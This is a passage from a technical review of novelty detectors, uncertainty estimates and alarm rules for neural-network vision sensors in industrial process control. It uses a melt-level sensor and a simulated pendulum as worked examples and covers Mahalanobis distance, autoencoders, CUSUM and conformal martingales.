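A later study did measure how good the accepted readings were. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained networks to estimate a number from an image, using 12 sets of small images, six synthetic and six real. Each network gave an estimate and an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. For their main detector, they fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, here a blend of four bell-shaped distributions, to the network's own features. The detector rejected an image if its features had a low density under the mixture, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images.

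This worked very well on synthetic images. In one test, the network had trained on simulated microscope pictures of 50 to 150 cells and then received pictures of 1 to 200 cells. Without the detector, the intervals contained the true count in about 54% of pictures. The detector rejected nearly half of the pictures, and the intervals contained the true count in about 89% of the rest. This implies that they did so in only about 13% of the rejected pictures, so the detector removed mostly bad readings.

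The detector hardly helped on the real images. One network, which estimated the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images, was trained on contracted hearts and tested on expanded ones. The detector rejected 29% of the images, but the share of intervals that contained the true volume rose only from about 73% to 75%. The share works out to about 68% for the rejected images, so the discarded readings were nearly as good as the ones the detector kept. The gains on the other five real datasets were also small.

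Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the real and synthetic results differ so much. They suggest that real images may need a better description of what is normal than a simple mixture. Their tests mostly involved a new range of values or a new place, not a dirty lens, so the result may not apply to splatter or fog. But every image and disturbance in the pendulum experiment was synthetic, so their study is a good reason to expect less from SAFE-OCC in a plant until someone tests it there.

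Engineers can run the same check on their own sensor before it controls anything, using labelled images that neither the sensor nor the detector has trained on, including disturbed ones. If the sensor's errors are similar on accepted and rejected images, the detector is mostly adding false alarms.

### Other ways to score the features

The support vector machine is only the last step of SAFE-OCC, and other scores can take its place. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance:

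$$d^2(v) = (v - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (v - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average feature list of the training images and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. In the two-feature example, the squared distance is 2 for each training image, 7.2 for the image with 20% haze, 16 for the repainted wall and 45 for the fog. Unlike the support vector machine's score, the distance keeps growing as an image's features move away from those of the training set.

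Its weakness is that it assumes normal images form a single rounded cloud. A classifier has a separate average for each category, which helps, but a vision sensor has no categories. As the pendulum swings through a full turn, for example, the image features probably trace a closed loop. The average would then lie in the empty middle of the loop and get the lowest possible novelty score, even though no normal image has features near that point.

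Results with the Mahalanobis distance also vary greatly between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute this to the overall size of the feature values, which differs a lot from image to image. Dividing each feature list by its Euclidean length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across 44 image classifiers. Doing the same for a vision sensor could be a mistake. In the two-feature example, fog halves both features, from (2.4, 0.6) to (1.2, 0.3), and the reading falls from 75% to 45%. Dividing by the length makes the two lists identical, so the foggy image would get the same score as the clean one. A classifier can often give the same answer when its features shrink, because the strongest category may stay the strongest, but a sensor's reading may depend directly on the size of its features.

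A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the closest few training images, so it would follow the pendulum's loop. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that such a detector must store the training features and search them for every new image. This is a minor problem for a plant with one fixed camera, because 5,400 images with 256 features each take up about 5.5 megabytes.

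An even simpler score has done well on industrial images. *Lightweight One-Class Anomaly Detection for Industrial Image Inspection* (2026) compared several one-class methods on photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, such as bottles, screws and leather, some with defects. The best method used principal component analysis to rebuild each feature list from the main directions in which normal images vary, and took the part it could not rebuild as the score. Its average AUROC of 0.829 was the highest of six methods, including a one-class support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour method and the Mahalanobis distance, even when the other methods used the best settings tried for each. The features were hand-designed measures of edges and texture, not a sensor's own, so the ranking might change in SAFE-OCC.

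The result is still a reason to be cautious about SAFE-OCC's optional last reduction, which keeps the directions in which the training images vary most and discards the rest. The winning method used exactly the discarded part to find defects. However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that a similar reduction improved many detectors on convolutional classifiers, and that the best detector depends on how the network arranges its features and how far the new images are from the old ones. An engineer should therefore compare several scores on the actual sensor, which takes little extra work once the features are available.

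### Features from large pretrained networks

The detector can also take its features from a large network pretrained on a huge variety of images. These features are much richer, but they lose the link to the sensor's reading. Keser and colleagues compared detectors that used the task network's internal values with detectors that used pretrained networks. They tested them on street scenes for automated driving, where the task network labeled every part of the picture. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of novelty that software had added to the pictures.

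| Source of features | Score | Unusual objects | Thick fog | Raindrops on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task network | Nearest neighbour | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Task network | GradNorm | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet50, trained on ordinary photographs | Gaussian mixture | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Grounding DINO, a large pretrained model | Normalizing flow | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A *normalizing flow* is a network that learns a reversible transformation h from the training features to a standard bell-shaped cloud. The density of a new image's features then follows from the formula

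$$\log p(v) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(h(v);\, 0, I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial h}{\partial v}\right|$$

and the novelty score is the negative of this value. The first term measures how central the transformed features are in the cloud, and the second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around them.

The nearest-neighbour result weakens the case for relying on the sensor's own features. The detector did worse than guessing on images with raindrops on the lens, which resemble splatter in a plant. But GradNorm detected the rain almost every time, so the task network did contain evidence of it. GradNorm measures how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights. It needs the category probabilities that a classifier produces, so it does not work directly on a sensor that outputs one number.

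The choice of score mattered for the pretrained features too. On the pictures with unusual objects, a one-class support vector machine reached an AUROC of only 0.58 with the Grounding DINO features, compared with 0.99 for the normalizing flow. The same type of support vector machine reached 0.93 with features from CLIP, another pretrained model. A poor result from SAFE-OCC's usual classifier therefore doesn't prove that the features are the cause.

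Even the best detector was less reliable when the change was slight. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures, it accepted none of the pictures with thick fog but 36% of those with light fog. It also accepted about 35% of a set of real rainy scenes, with rain in the street but not on the lens.

These figures measure how well a detector recognizes novel pictures, and a detector that ignores light fog may be right to do so. Keser and colleagues therefore also checked whether rejecting novel pictures improved the task network's results. They took a network trained on pictures of German streets, tested it on Indian ones and kept only the 25% that looked most familiar. Its score for overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100. The detector did find the harder pictures, but the improvement was small given that three quarters of the pictures were rejected.

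## Detectors separate from the sensor, and the sensor's own uncertainty

A separate detector takes the camera's image directly, so it can pick up changes that the sensor's features leave out. But it may also react to changes that don't harm the reading.

### Detection by reconstruction

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder E compresses an image V of N pixels into a short code c, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. Engineers train both halves on the vision sensor's own training images until the rebuilt images match the originals closely. The novelty score of a new image is then its average squared error per pixel:

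$$c = E(V) \qquad\qquad \hat V = D(c) \qquad\qquad s(V) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_i - \hat V_i\big)^2$$

The code is too short to record every pixel. After training, it mostly records what varies between training images, such as the level of the melt, and the decoder fills in what stays the same. If splatter lands on the lens, no number in the code represents it, so the decoder reconstructs the vessel without the splatter or with a smudge in its place. The difference between the reconstruction and the camera image raises the score.

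A toy version has two pixels, one on the vessel wall just above the melt surface and one on the polymer just below it. Their brightness values are (0.9, 0.1) when the vessel is 75% full. As in the earlier toy sensor, a fuller vessel brings the surface nearer the lamp, which multiplies both values by the same factor. That factor never falls below 0.83 in the training images. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns to replace any pair of values with the nearest multiple of (0.9, 0.1). The vessel is 75% full in every row of the table.

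| New image | Original | Rebuilt | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0 | 75% |
| Fog, half the contrast | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.72, 0.08) | 0.024 | 45% |
| Stray light, 0.1 added to both | (1.00, 0.20) | (1.01, 0.11) | 0.004 | 75% |
| Lamp at half power | (0.45, 0.05) | (0.45, 0.05) | 0 | 45% |

If camera noise alone produces scores of up to 0.001, a threshold at that value catches the fog. It also rejects the image with stray light, even though its reading is correct. The failing lamp is more worrying because it spoils the reading as badly as the fog does, but the autoencoder rebuilds the image perfectly, since a dimmer image is still a multiple of (0.9, 0.1).

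Autoencoders used in practice are not linear, and it is hard to predict which unfamiliar images they will reconstruct well. A longer code improves the reconstruction of ordinary images, but often of unfamiliar ones too. If a camera slips so that a 60% level looks like 70%, the reconstruction error may not increase, because the decoder can reproduce an image of a vessel at 70%.

False alarms arise partly because the score weights every pixel's squared error equally. A cloud behind a flare that changes 40% of the pixels by 0.1 scores 0.004, while a smear across the melt's surface that changes 1% of the pixels by 0.5 scores 0.0025. Engineers can reduce this problem by summing the errors only over the part of the image that matters for the reading.

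### The patent's two checks

*Systems and methods of monitoring and controlling an industrial process*, the ExxonMobil patent (US 11,513,496), combines a reconstruction check with a feature check. The reconstruction check uses an autoencoder to rebuild the raw camera image and measures the error. Separately, a "filtering" autoencoder cleans the image, and the sensor's network turns the cleaned image into a reading. The feature check compares the network's internal values, or "fingerprint", with a database of fingerprints from the training images. Each check produces a confidence value, and the two together can trigger an alarm for operators and engineers.

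Pairing the checks makes sense because each can detect problems that the other misses. In the toy example, the reconstruction check misses the failing lamp, but a feature check should detect it because the edge feature falls from 2.4 to 1.2. Conversely, a smear whose lower edge resembles the melt's surface may produce ordinary features but have a texture that the autoencoder can't reconstruct.

The patent also describes a variant that compares the autoencoder's code for an image with the codes of the training images. This would also catch the failing lamp, since the code for that image corresponds to a factor of 0.5 and no training image has a factor below 0.83. The autoencoder already computes the code when it reconstructs an image, so an engineer can use both scores with little extra computation.

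Both checks measure resemblance to the training images, not measurement accuracy. The patent nevertheless suggests that a confidence of 75% may mean that the video data is 75% accurate. It also allows the controller to disregard readings with low confidence. Estimating the expected error from resemblance requires labelled images with disturbances, and the relationship may differ between fog and splatter.

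### Cleaning the image before measuring

The filtering autoencoder is meant to remove the disturbance so that the sensor can keep working. The patent tests it on the simulated pendulum by comparing two sensors that are identical except that one has a filtering autoencoder in front of it. The table also gives the error, from the SAFE-OCC experiment, of a sensor trained on images with the same disturbance.

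| Images | No cleaning | With cleaning | Sensor trained on the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.024 | 0.023 | – |
| Noise | 0.598 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Blur | 0.165 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Splatter | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.055 |
| Shifted camera | 0.750 | 0.526 | 0.199 |
| Blockages | 1.092 | 0.699 | 0.293 |
| Fog | 1.141 | 0.991 | 0.066 |

Cleaning removes about 90% of the error from noise and 81% from blur, but only 40% from splatter and 13% from fog. Training the sensor on the disturbance works better in all six cases, though the comparison somewhat favors training because each trained sensor had to handle only one disturbance. But a sensor trained on foggy images measures the angle to within about 4°, so the images still contain the information that cleaning failed to recover.

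When a blockage hides the pendulum completely, neither image cleaning nor training can recover the missing information. At best, cleaning replaces the missing part with a plausible guess.

That guess can also hide the fault. Suppose splatter covers the extruder's vessel between 60% and 90%. The filtering autoencoder has learned to output ordinary pictures of the vessel, so it fills the gap with a melt surface, perhaps at 75%. The sensor then receives a sharp, normal-looking picture and reads 75%, whatever the true level is. If C is the cleaning step and s is the novelty score, a detector placed after the cleaning computes s(C(V)) instead of s(V). This score stays low whenever the cleaned picture looks like a training image, even if the surface is in the wrong place, so more realistic repairs make the fault harder to detect.

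The patent's feature check has this weakness because it works on the cleaned image, while the reconstruction check avoids it by using the raw image. The patent also claims a method that measures how much the cleaning step changed the image. But a large correction is not always a bad one. Heavy noise changes almost every pixel, yet the pendulum sensor's error on those images after cleaning is only 0.057.

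By 2026, image restoration was good enough to keep a real control loop working despite degraded images. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) repaired the images from two cameras before they reached the network that controlled a robot arm. For each image, a small router network chose one of seven repair networks. The researchers trained the system on pairs of frames, one clean and one degraded in software by rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, low light or compression.

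The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. With motion blur added to the live video, repairing the images raised its success from 3 to 35 of 40 trials. In a dimmed room with noise added to the video, repair raised its success from 0 to 33 of 40. Without disturbances, it succeeded in all 40 trials with or without the repair system. Repairing both images took 1.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for almost any process.

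This is much stronger evidence for cleaning than the pendulum table, but the system had trained on the same kinds of disturbance, and the dimmed room was the only physical one. Fang and colleagues leave lens contamination to future work, so the tests don't cover the splattered lens. In simulation, though, the system kept between 70% and 97% of the controller's normal performance under six unfamiliar kinds of disturbance. However, the router always applies some repair, even when the image can't be recovered.

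The simulated version also replaced everything except the robot and its task objects with a plain background, which helped more than repairing the colours. But in a plant, this would discard the texture of the vessel wall and other background evidence that a later detector could use.

### Brightness and sharpness checks

Many camera faults show up in simple measurements of the picture, which makes these a natural baseline for any trained detector. Brightness is the average pixel value. A common measure of sharpness compares each pixel with its four neighbours and takes the variance of the result over the picture:

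$$L_{r,c} = 4V_{r,c} - V_{r-1,c} - V_{r+1,c} - V_{r,c-1} - V_{r,c+1}$$

On plain wall, L is zero. At a sharp edge between wall (0.9) and polymer (0.1), L is 0.8 on one side and −0.8 on the other. If blur spreads the edge into four equal steps, the largest values fall to 0.2 and −0.2, which cuts the edge's contribution to the variance to one sixteenth. Independent random noise with standard deviation σ instead adds 20σ² to the variance, so an unusually high sharpness value should also raise an alarm.

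A check on the average brightness of the whole picture can miss a failing lamp, because a rising melt also darkens the picture. If wall with a brightness of 0.9 fills the picture above the melt and polymer with a brightness of 0.1 fills the rest, the average is 0.9 − 0.8L, where L is the level as a fraction. The average is 0.42 at a level of 60% and 0.18 at 90%. A lamp at half power lowers the 60% picture to 0.21, the same as a normal picture at 86%. A patch of wall that the melt never reaches would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, which is easy to detect.

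Such checks need very little computation, and a technician who gets an alarm for a dark picture knows where to look. They can also reject usable images, as the picture-property monitor for landing aircraft did in heavy fog. A more elaborate detector should at least outperform them on the plant's own images.

### Comparing batches of images

A lamp that fades over several weeks may never push a single image over a threshold, but it changes the images as a group. In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing* (2023), Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues tested whether comparing batches could reveal hardware problems such as a defective camera flash. They used 6,131 photographs from a German carmaker's press shop, where a network classified parts as normal or faulty.

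Their method first reduces each photograph to a shorter list of numbers. They tried four sources for this list: the sorting network's 2,048 inner features, its probabilities for the two categories, its final decisions, and the features of an untrained network. A statistical test then compares the new batch with the training images. One of the two tests they tried, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature in the two groups:

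$$Z = \sup_{z}\,\big|F_{\text{train}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\big|$$

It converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. With K features there are K chances of a false alarm, so the method raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. The other test, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a kernel to compare all the features at once.

Jin and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, none of the eight combinations of list and test raised an alarm on new photographs taken under the same conditions. In the second, the researchers used software to simulate two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, underexposure and overexposure. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected all six faults with every list, while the other test missed overexposure when it used the category probabilities. Every combination raised an alarm in the last two experiments,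 one using only photographs of faulty parts and the other only photographs from a camera type missing from the training set.

The drawback is that detection can require hundreds of images. With the category probabilities and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, 50 photographs were enough to detect random noise, but underexposure took 500 and overexposure 600. A vision sensor that takes ten images per second needs a minute to collect 600, and a frozen reading can trip the extruder in about 20 seconds. The test also assumes independent images, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If the sensor took one image every ten seconds to reduce this similarity, collecting 600 would take 100 minutes.

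That is too slow for a sudden splash but could be fast enough for a film that builds up on the lens. If the film lowers the reading by 1 point per hour, the error would grow by about 1.7 points while the batch accumulates. It is unclear whether the test could detect such a small change.

A plant would also have to change what the test compares. Jin and colleagues used the network's outputs in their batch-size trial, but a controller keeps a vision sensor's output near the setpoint, so the distribution of readings can look normal even when the readings are wrong. Comparing the network's inner features would be better. The test also responds to changes in the product as well as the camera, as the batch of faulty parts showed. A new setpoint could therefore trigger it, so engineers should compare new images with training images at similar readings.

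The results come from simulated faults, with one published p-value per condition, so they don't establish how often the method would raise false alarms over months of use. The researchers also leave separating harmful changes from harmless ones to later work.

### Training a monitor on the sensor's failures

One way to separate them is to train the monitor on examples of failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a network that finds people in pictures. They labelled a picture unsafe if the network had missed anyone in it. Their monitor turns the network's inner features into a list of numbers a, and the features of DINO, a large pretrained image network, into a list b. It then measures how well the two lists align:

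$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Training makes this value high for safe pictures and low for unsafe ones.

The network found 64.3% of the people in familiar kinds of pictures. In the pictures the monitor accepted, the network found 84.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Three standard novelty detectors raised the share found only to about 65%, presumably because most of the pictures with missed people did not look novel.

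The advantage nearly disappeared on drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unfamiliar pictures. The network found an average of 34.2% of the people in the unfamiliar pictures that the new monitor accepted, and 32.8% in those that a nearest-neighbour detector accepted. Learning from failures seems to help mainly with failures like those in the training set.

Engineers could train a similar monitor for a vision sensor by labelling each training image unsafe if the reading's error exceeds the tolerance τ. They would need many bad readings, most of which would probably have to come from simulated disturbances.

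### Can the sensor give its own error bar?

A reading of 75 ± 3% would be more useful than a novelty score, because engineers could compare the error bar directly with the tolerance. Several methods can produce such an error bar.

**Predicted variance.** The network outputs a standard deviation σ alongside its estimate μ. Training minimises

$$\sum_k \left[\frac{(y_k-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \frac12\log\sigma_k^2\right]$$

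The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large. If the errors follow a bell curve, μ ± 1.64σ should contain the true value 90% of the time. But σ is also an output of the network, so on a novel image, training constrains it no more than it constrains the reading.

**Ensembles.** Engineers train M networks from different random starting weights and use their disagreement as a warning. If each network also predicts its own variance, the combined estimate and variance are

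$$\hat\mu = \frac1M\sum_{j}\mu_j \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac1M\sum_{j}\left[(\hat\mu-\mu_j)^2 + \sigma_j^2\right]$$

The two toy sensors from earlier, f and g, form a small ensemble. Both read 75% on a clean image, but in fog f reads 45% and g reads 85%. Their average is 65%, and their disagreement alone gives a standard deviation of 20 points. Two networks that both resembled f would both read 45%, with no disagreement to warn of the error. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) notes that ensembles of image-reconstruction networks have the same weakness, since their members share training data and can all fail together.

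To build a **conformal interval**, engineers measure the sensor's errors on labelled images it did not train on, and find the value q that about 90% of the errors do not exceed. The interval is ŷ ± q. For any network, it contains the true value at least 90% of the time, provided that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. Fog breaks this condition, so if q is 3 points, the toy sensor can report 45 ± 3% for a vessel that is 75% full.

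Gustafsson and colleagues also tested these methods on their 12 sets of images. They adjusted all the intervals to contain 90% of the true values on familiar images. On the two synthetic sets without a shift, coverage (the share of true values inside the intervals) stayed close to 90%. In the cell-counting test, which mixed familiar and unfamiliar cell counts, coverage fell to about 59% for an ensemble with predicted variances. Coverage fell step by step as the researchers narrowed the range of cell counts in the training images.

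None of the five basic methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real sets. Coverage was between 82% and 89% on two of them, but only 55% to 70% for most methods on images of tissue from a different hospital. On the synthetic sets, rejecting images for which the sensor predicted a high variance barely helped, while rejecting images with unusual features, using a novelty score computed from the same network, worked very well.

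### What newer methods have changed

Later work has improved the error bars, but they are still unreliable on unfamiliar images. In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2025) separately train one network for the estimate and another for the noise. They then hold the noise estimate fixed while training an ensemble or a similar method. They retested eight of the image sets from the 2023 study and scored each method by the average logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true value, so higher is better.

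For an ensemble that estimated a chair's angle, the new training raised the score from −0.32 to −0.09 on familiar angles. On a test set that included angles outside the training range, the score rose from −93.4 to −71.1, which is still very poor. A conventional method based on random sampling of the network's weights scored −4.7 on that test, far better than either ensemble, but −2.84 on familiar angles, worse than both. Its intervals were probably wide everywhere, which helps with unfamiliar images but makes the intervals for ordinary readings wider than they need to be.

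A broader test used engineering measurements rather than images. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven datasets, including the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. The methods' intervals were meant to contain 95% of the true values. Under familiar conditions, the conformal methods came close to 95% on every dataset. Under the largest shifts from those conditions, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval.

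One dataset came from a low-cost air-quality sensor, which the researchers calibrated on data from before December and tested from December to March. One method's intervals contained the true value in at least 93% of held-out hours from the calibration period but only 69% to 74% of hours in the test period, so checking the sensor in autumn would not have revealed the problem.

Under the largest shifts, the ensembles' intervals still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow and contained only 60% of the true values. A plant could therefore use the disagreement among ensemble members as another novelty score, with a threshold based on tests with disturbed images, instead of trusting it as an error bar in percentage points.

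Conformal methods can adapt if they have data from the new conditions. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this with the heart images from the 2023 study, drawing the calibration images from the same shifted group as the test images. In a plant, this would require labelled images taken through the splattered lens, which wouldn't be available when the splatter first lands.

A weighted version needs only unlabelled examples of the new conditions. It gives each calibration example x the weight

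$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. If too few calibration examples resemble the new conditions, the method declines to give a finite interval. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, it declined for 85% of points on average under the largest shifts. Where it did answer, coverage was usually close to 95%, but it fell to 67% for the few answers it gave on concrete. For a vision sensor, a refusal could serve as an alarm. However, the method assumes that the same input still implies the same true value, so it can't detect a frozen frame or a shifted view that passes for a normal one.

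*Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from the image with fixed mathematical filters. It passes them to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an image's features move away from those of the training images. Because the filters are not learned, the features cannot overfit the training images. The paper proposes this method as a simple baseline for judging more complex ones, including on medical images from new institutions.

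A level sensor would need the version that keeps track of position, because the simplest version averages the filters' responses over the whole picture and discards much of the information about where the melt's surface is. Intervals can also be too wide to be informative. In one test by Lawal and colleagues, a Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value in a ship dataset but were twice as wide as the quantity's entire range.

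## Turning novelty scores into alarms

A control system needs a yes-or-no signal, and the simplest way to get one is to flag every image whose novelty score passes a threshold. But a continuously running camera takes so many images that even a low error rate produces frequent errors, so a usable alarm has to combine evidence from several images.

### False flags add up

Suppose the scores of normal images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of splattered images follow the same curve centred on 3. A threshold of 2 flags 2.3% of the normal images and misses 16% of the splattered ones. A threshold of 3 flags 0.13% of the normal images but misses half of the splattered ones. Because the curves overlap, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other.

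The early detector that Pulsipher and colleagues built for pendulum sensor A accepted 98.57% of normal images. With a camera that takes one image per second, or 86,400 a day, it would raise about 1,240 false flags a day. If splatter covers the lens for ten minutes once a month, a detector with this false-flag rate that catches every splattered image would raise 600 correct flags and about 37,000 false ones that month, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

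Control rooms already have too many alarms. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas and 1,500 in petrochemicals, compared with the 144 recommended by EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users. A single camera could double an operator's load. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists chattering alarms, which are set off by noise and disturbances, among the four main causes of overload. A common remedy for chattering is a *deadband*, where the alarm might turn on at a score of 3 and stay on until the score falls below 2.

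### Several flags in a row

Another common remedy is to wait for n flags in a row before raising an alarm. If a detector falsely flags a share p of N images a day, and the errors are independent, the number of false alarms per day is about Npⁿ. For N = 86,400, p = 0.0143 and n = 3, this is about 0.25, or one every four days.

But the errors are not independent. A reflection that makes one normal image look odd is usually still there a second later. If r is the probability that one false flag follows another, the number of false alarms per day is

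$$N p\,(1-r)\,r^{2}$$

With r = 0.9, the 1,240 false flags come in about 124 bursts, and 81% of the bursts last at least three images. The plant gets about 100 false alarms a day instead of one every four days. Per-image accuracy does not reflect this difference because it ignores the order of the errors.

Missed detections also cluster. A camera bracket that slips stays in its new position, so the detector might flag every image after a large slip and none after a small one, no matter how many images it checks.

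Running several detectors and accepting a flag from any of them adds up their errors. Sensor A's late detector falsely flags 2.73% of images, so if the two detectors err independently, the pair flags

$$1 - (1-0.0143)(1-0.0273) \approx 4.1\%$$

of normal images, or about 3,560 a day. Requiring three flags in a row from the pair, whichever detector they come from, would give about six false alarms a day. Requiring all three from the same detector would give about two. The stricter rule is slower only when the detectors take turns at flagging a disturbance.

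### Adding up weak evidence

A thin film on the lens may raise every score slightly without pushing any of them over a threshold. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

Here s is the novelty score and k is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero on normal images. The alarm sounds when C passes a limit H.

Suppose k is 0.5 and H is 5. Three normal images score 0.2, −0.6 and 0.9, so C becomes 0, 0 and 0.4. A film then forms, and the next six images score 1.4, 0.8, 1.7, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9. C becomes 1.3, 1.6, 2.8, 2.6, 3.7 and 5.1. The alarm sounds on the sixth of these images, although no single score reached 2.

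With H at 5, however, normal images would cause a false alarm about every 15 minutes. The table compares three rules tuned to give about one false alarm a month at one image per second, if scores are independent and follow the bell curve. It shows the average number of images each rule needs to detect a disturbance that raises the average score by 1, 3 or 6 standard deviations.

| Rule | Raised by 1 | Raised by 3 | Raised by 6 |
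|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 4.94 | 24,500 (7 hours) | 38 | 1 |
| Three in a row above 2.44 | 2,600 (43 minutes) | 6 | 3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, H = 13 | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A cumulative sum detects slight changes far faster than waiting for three high scores in a row, and it is no slower for large changes. A single very high score is the quickest sign of a sudden, severe disturbance, so a plant could reasonably use both a cumulative-sum alarm and a single-score alarm.

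### Betting against normality

The table depends on knowing the shape of the score distribution. A *conformal martingale* does not need this because it uses only the ranks of the scores. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) describe it as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the images are no longer normal.

For each new image, the software computes a p-value, which is the share of reference images with a novelty score at least as high. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The software then multiplies the capital B by a betting function f that pays out on small p-values:

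$$B_t = B_{t-1}\, f(p_t) \qquad\qquad \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{for example } f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The condition on f makes the bet fair, so on normal images the capital neither grows nor shrinks on average. The probability that it ever reaches c on such images is therefore at most 1/c. If the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the camera runs.

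Suppose four normal images have p-values of 0.64, 0.16, 0.81 and 0.36. The capital falls to 0.63, rises to 0.78, then falls to 0.43 and 0.36. After splatter lands, each new image has a p-value of 0.01, which multiplies the capital by 5. The capital grows to 1.8, 9, 45 and 226, so the alarm sounds on the fourth splattered image.

A long normal period makes this test slower to detect a change. The average capital stays at 1 only because of rare large wins, and in a typical run the gambler loses about 18% of the remaining capital per image. After a normal day at one image per second, the gambler would need almost three hours of splattered images to win back the losses.

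Vovk and colleagues therefore also use a version that restarts the betting whenever the capital drops below 1:

$$B_t = \max(1,\, B_{t-1})\, f(p_t)$$

This version has a weaker guarantee, which is that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c images. To limit false alarms to an average of one a month at one image per second, c has to be about 2.6 million. Splattered images with p-values of 0.01 reach that threshold in ten images.

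Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that even restarted versions like this can be much slower than necessary. Their method starts a new bet at every image and spreads the stakes over several betting functions. Its delay is roughly

$$\frac{\log c}{D}$$

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new images differ from the old ones. They also proved that no method can do substantially better when the change comes late. For a bell curve that moves by one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so the delay is about 30 images, close to the CUSUM's 26. Ready-made software exists too: the package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes both a standard martingale and a restarting version.

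All these guarantees require images in no special order, and the theory of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also assumes that the images are independent. Video breaks both conditions. If a normal but slightly unusual view with a p-value of 0.1 stays in front of the camera, each image multiplies the capital by 1.58, and eleven images raise it from 1 to over 150.

### Experiments with vehicles

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) adapted these tests to video. In a driving simulator, a network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a learned controller applied the brakes. The network was trained on 8,160 images with rain settings between 0 and 20, out of a maximum of 100.

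They then ran 200 braking episodes in which the rain level gradually changed. It stayed at or below 20 in 108 episodes and went above 20 in the other 92. The rain affected the picture but not the road. In one of the rainy episodes, the distance error grew to almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

One of their detectors was a network trained to map normal images close to a central point, with the distance from that point as the novelty score. To limit the effect of correlated frames, it computed the gambler's capital from only the last N frames, averaging over a family of betting functions:

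$$B_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-N+1}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

The other detector used an autoencoder that reconstructed each image several times with random variations. It computed a capital from those reconstructions and fed the logarithm of that capital into a cumulative sum.

| Detector | Setting | False alarms | Misses | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 10 frames, lower threshold | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 14.4 frames |
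| Distance from centre | 10 frames, higher threshold | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 frames |
| Distance from centre | 20 frames, highest threshold | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 frames |
| Autoencoder | 10 reconstructions | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 frames |

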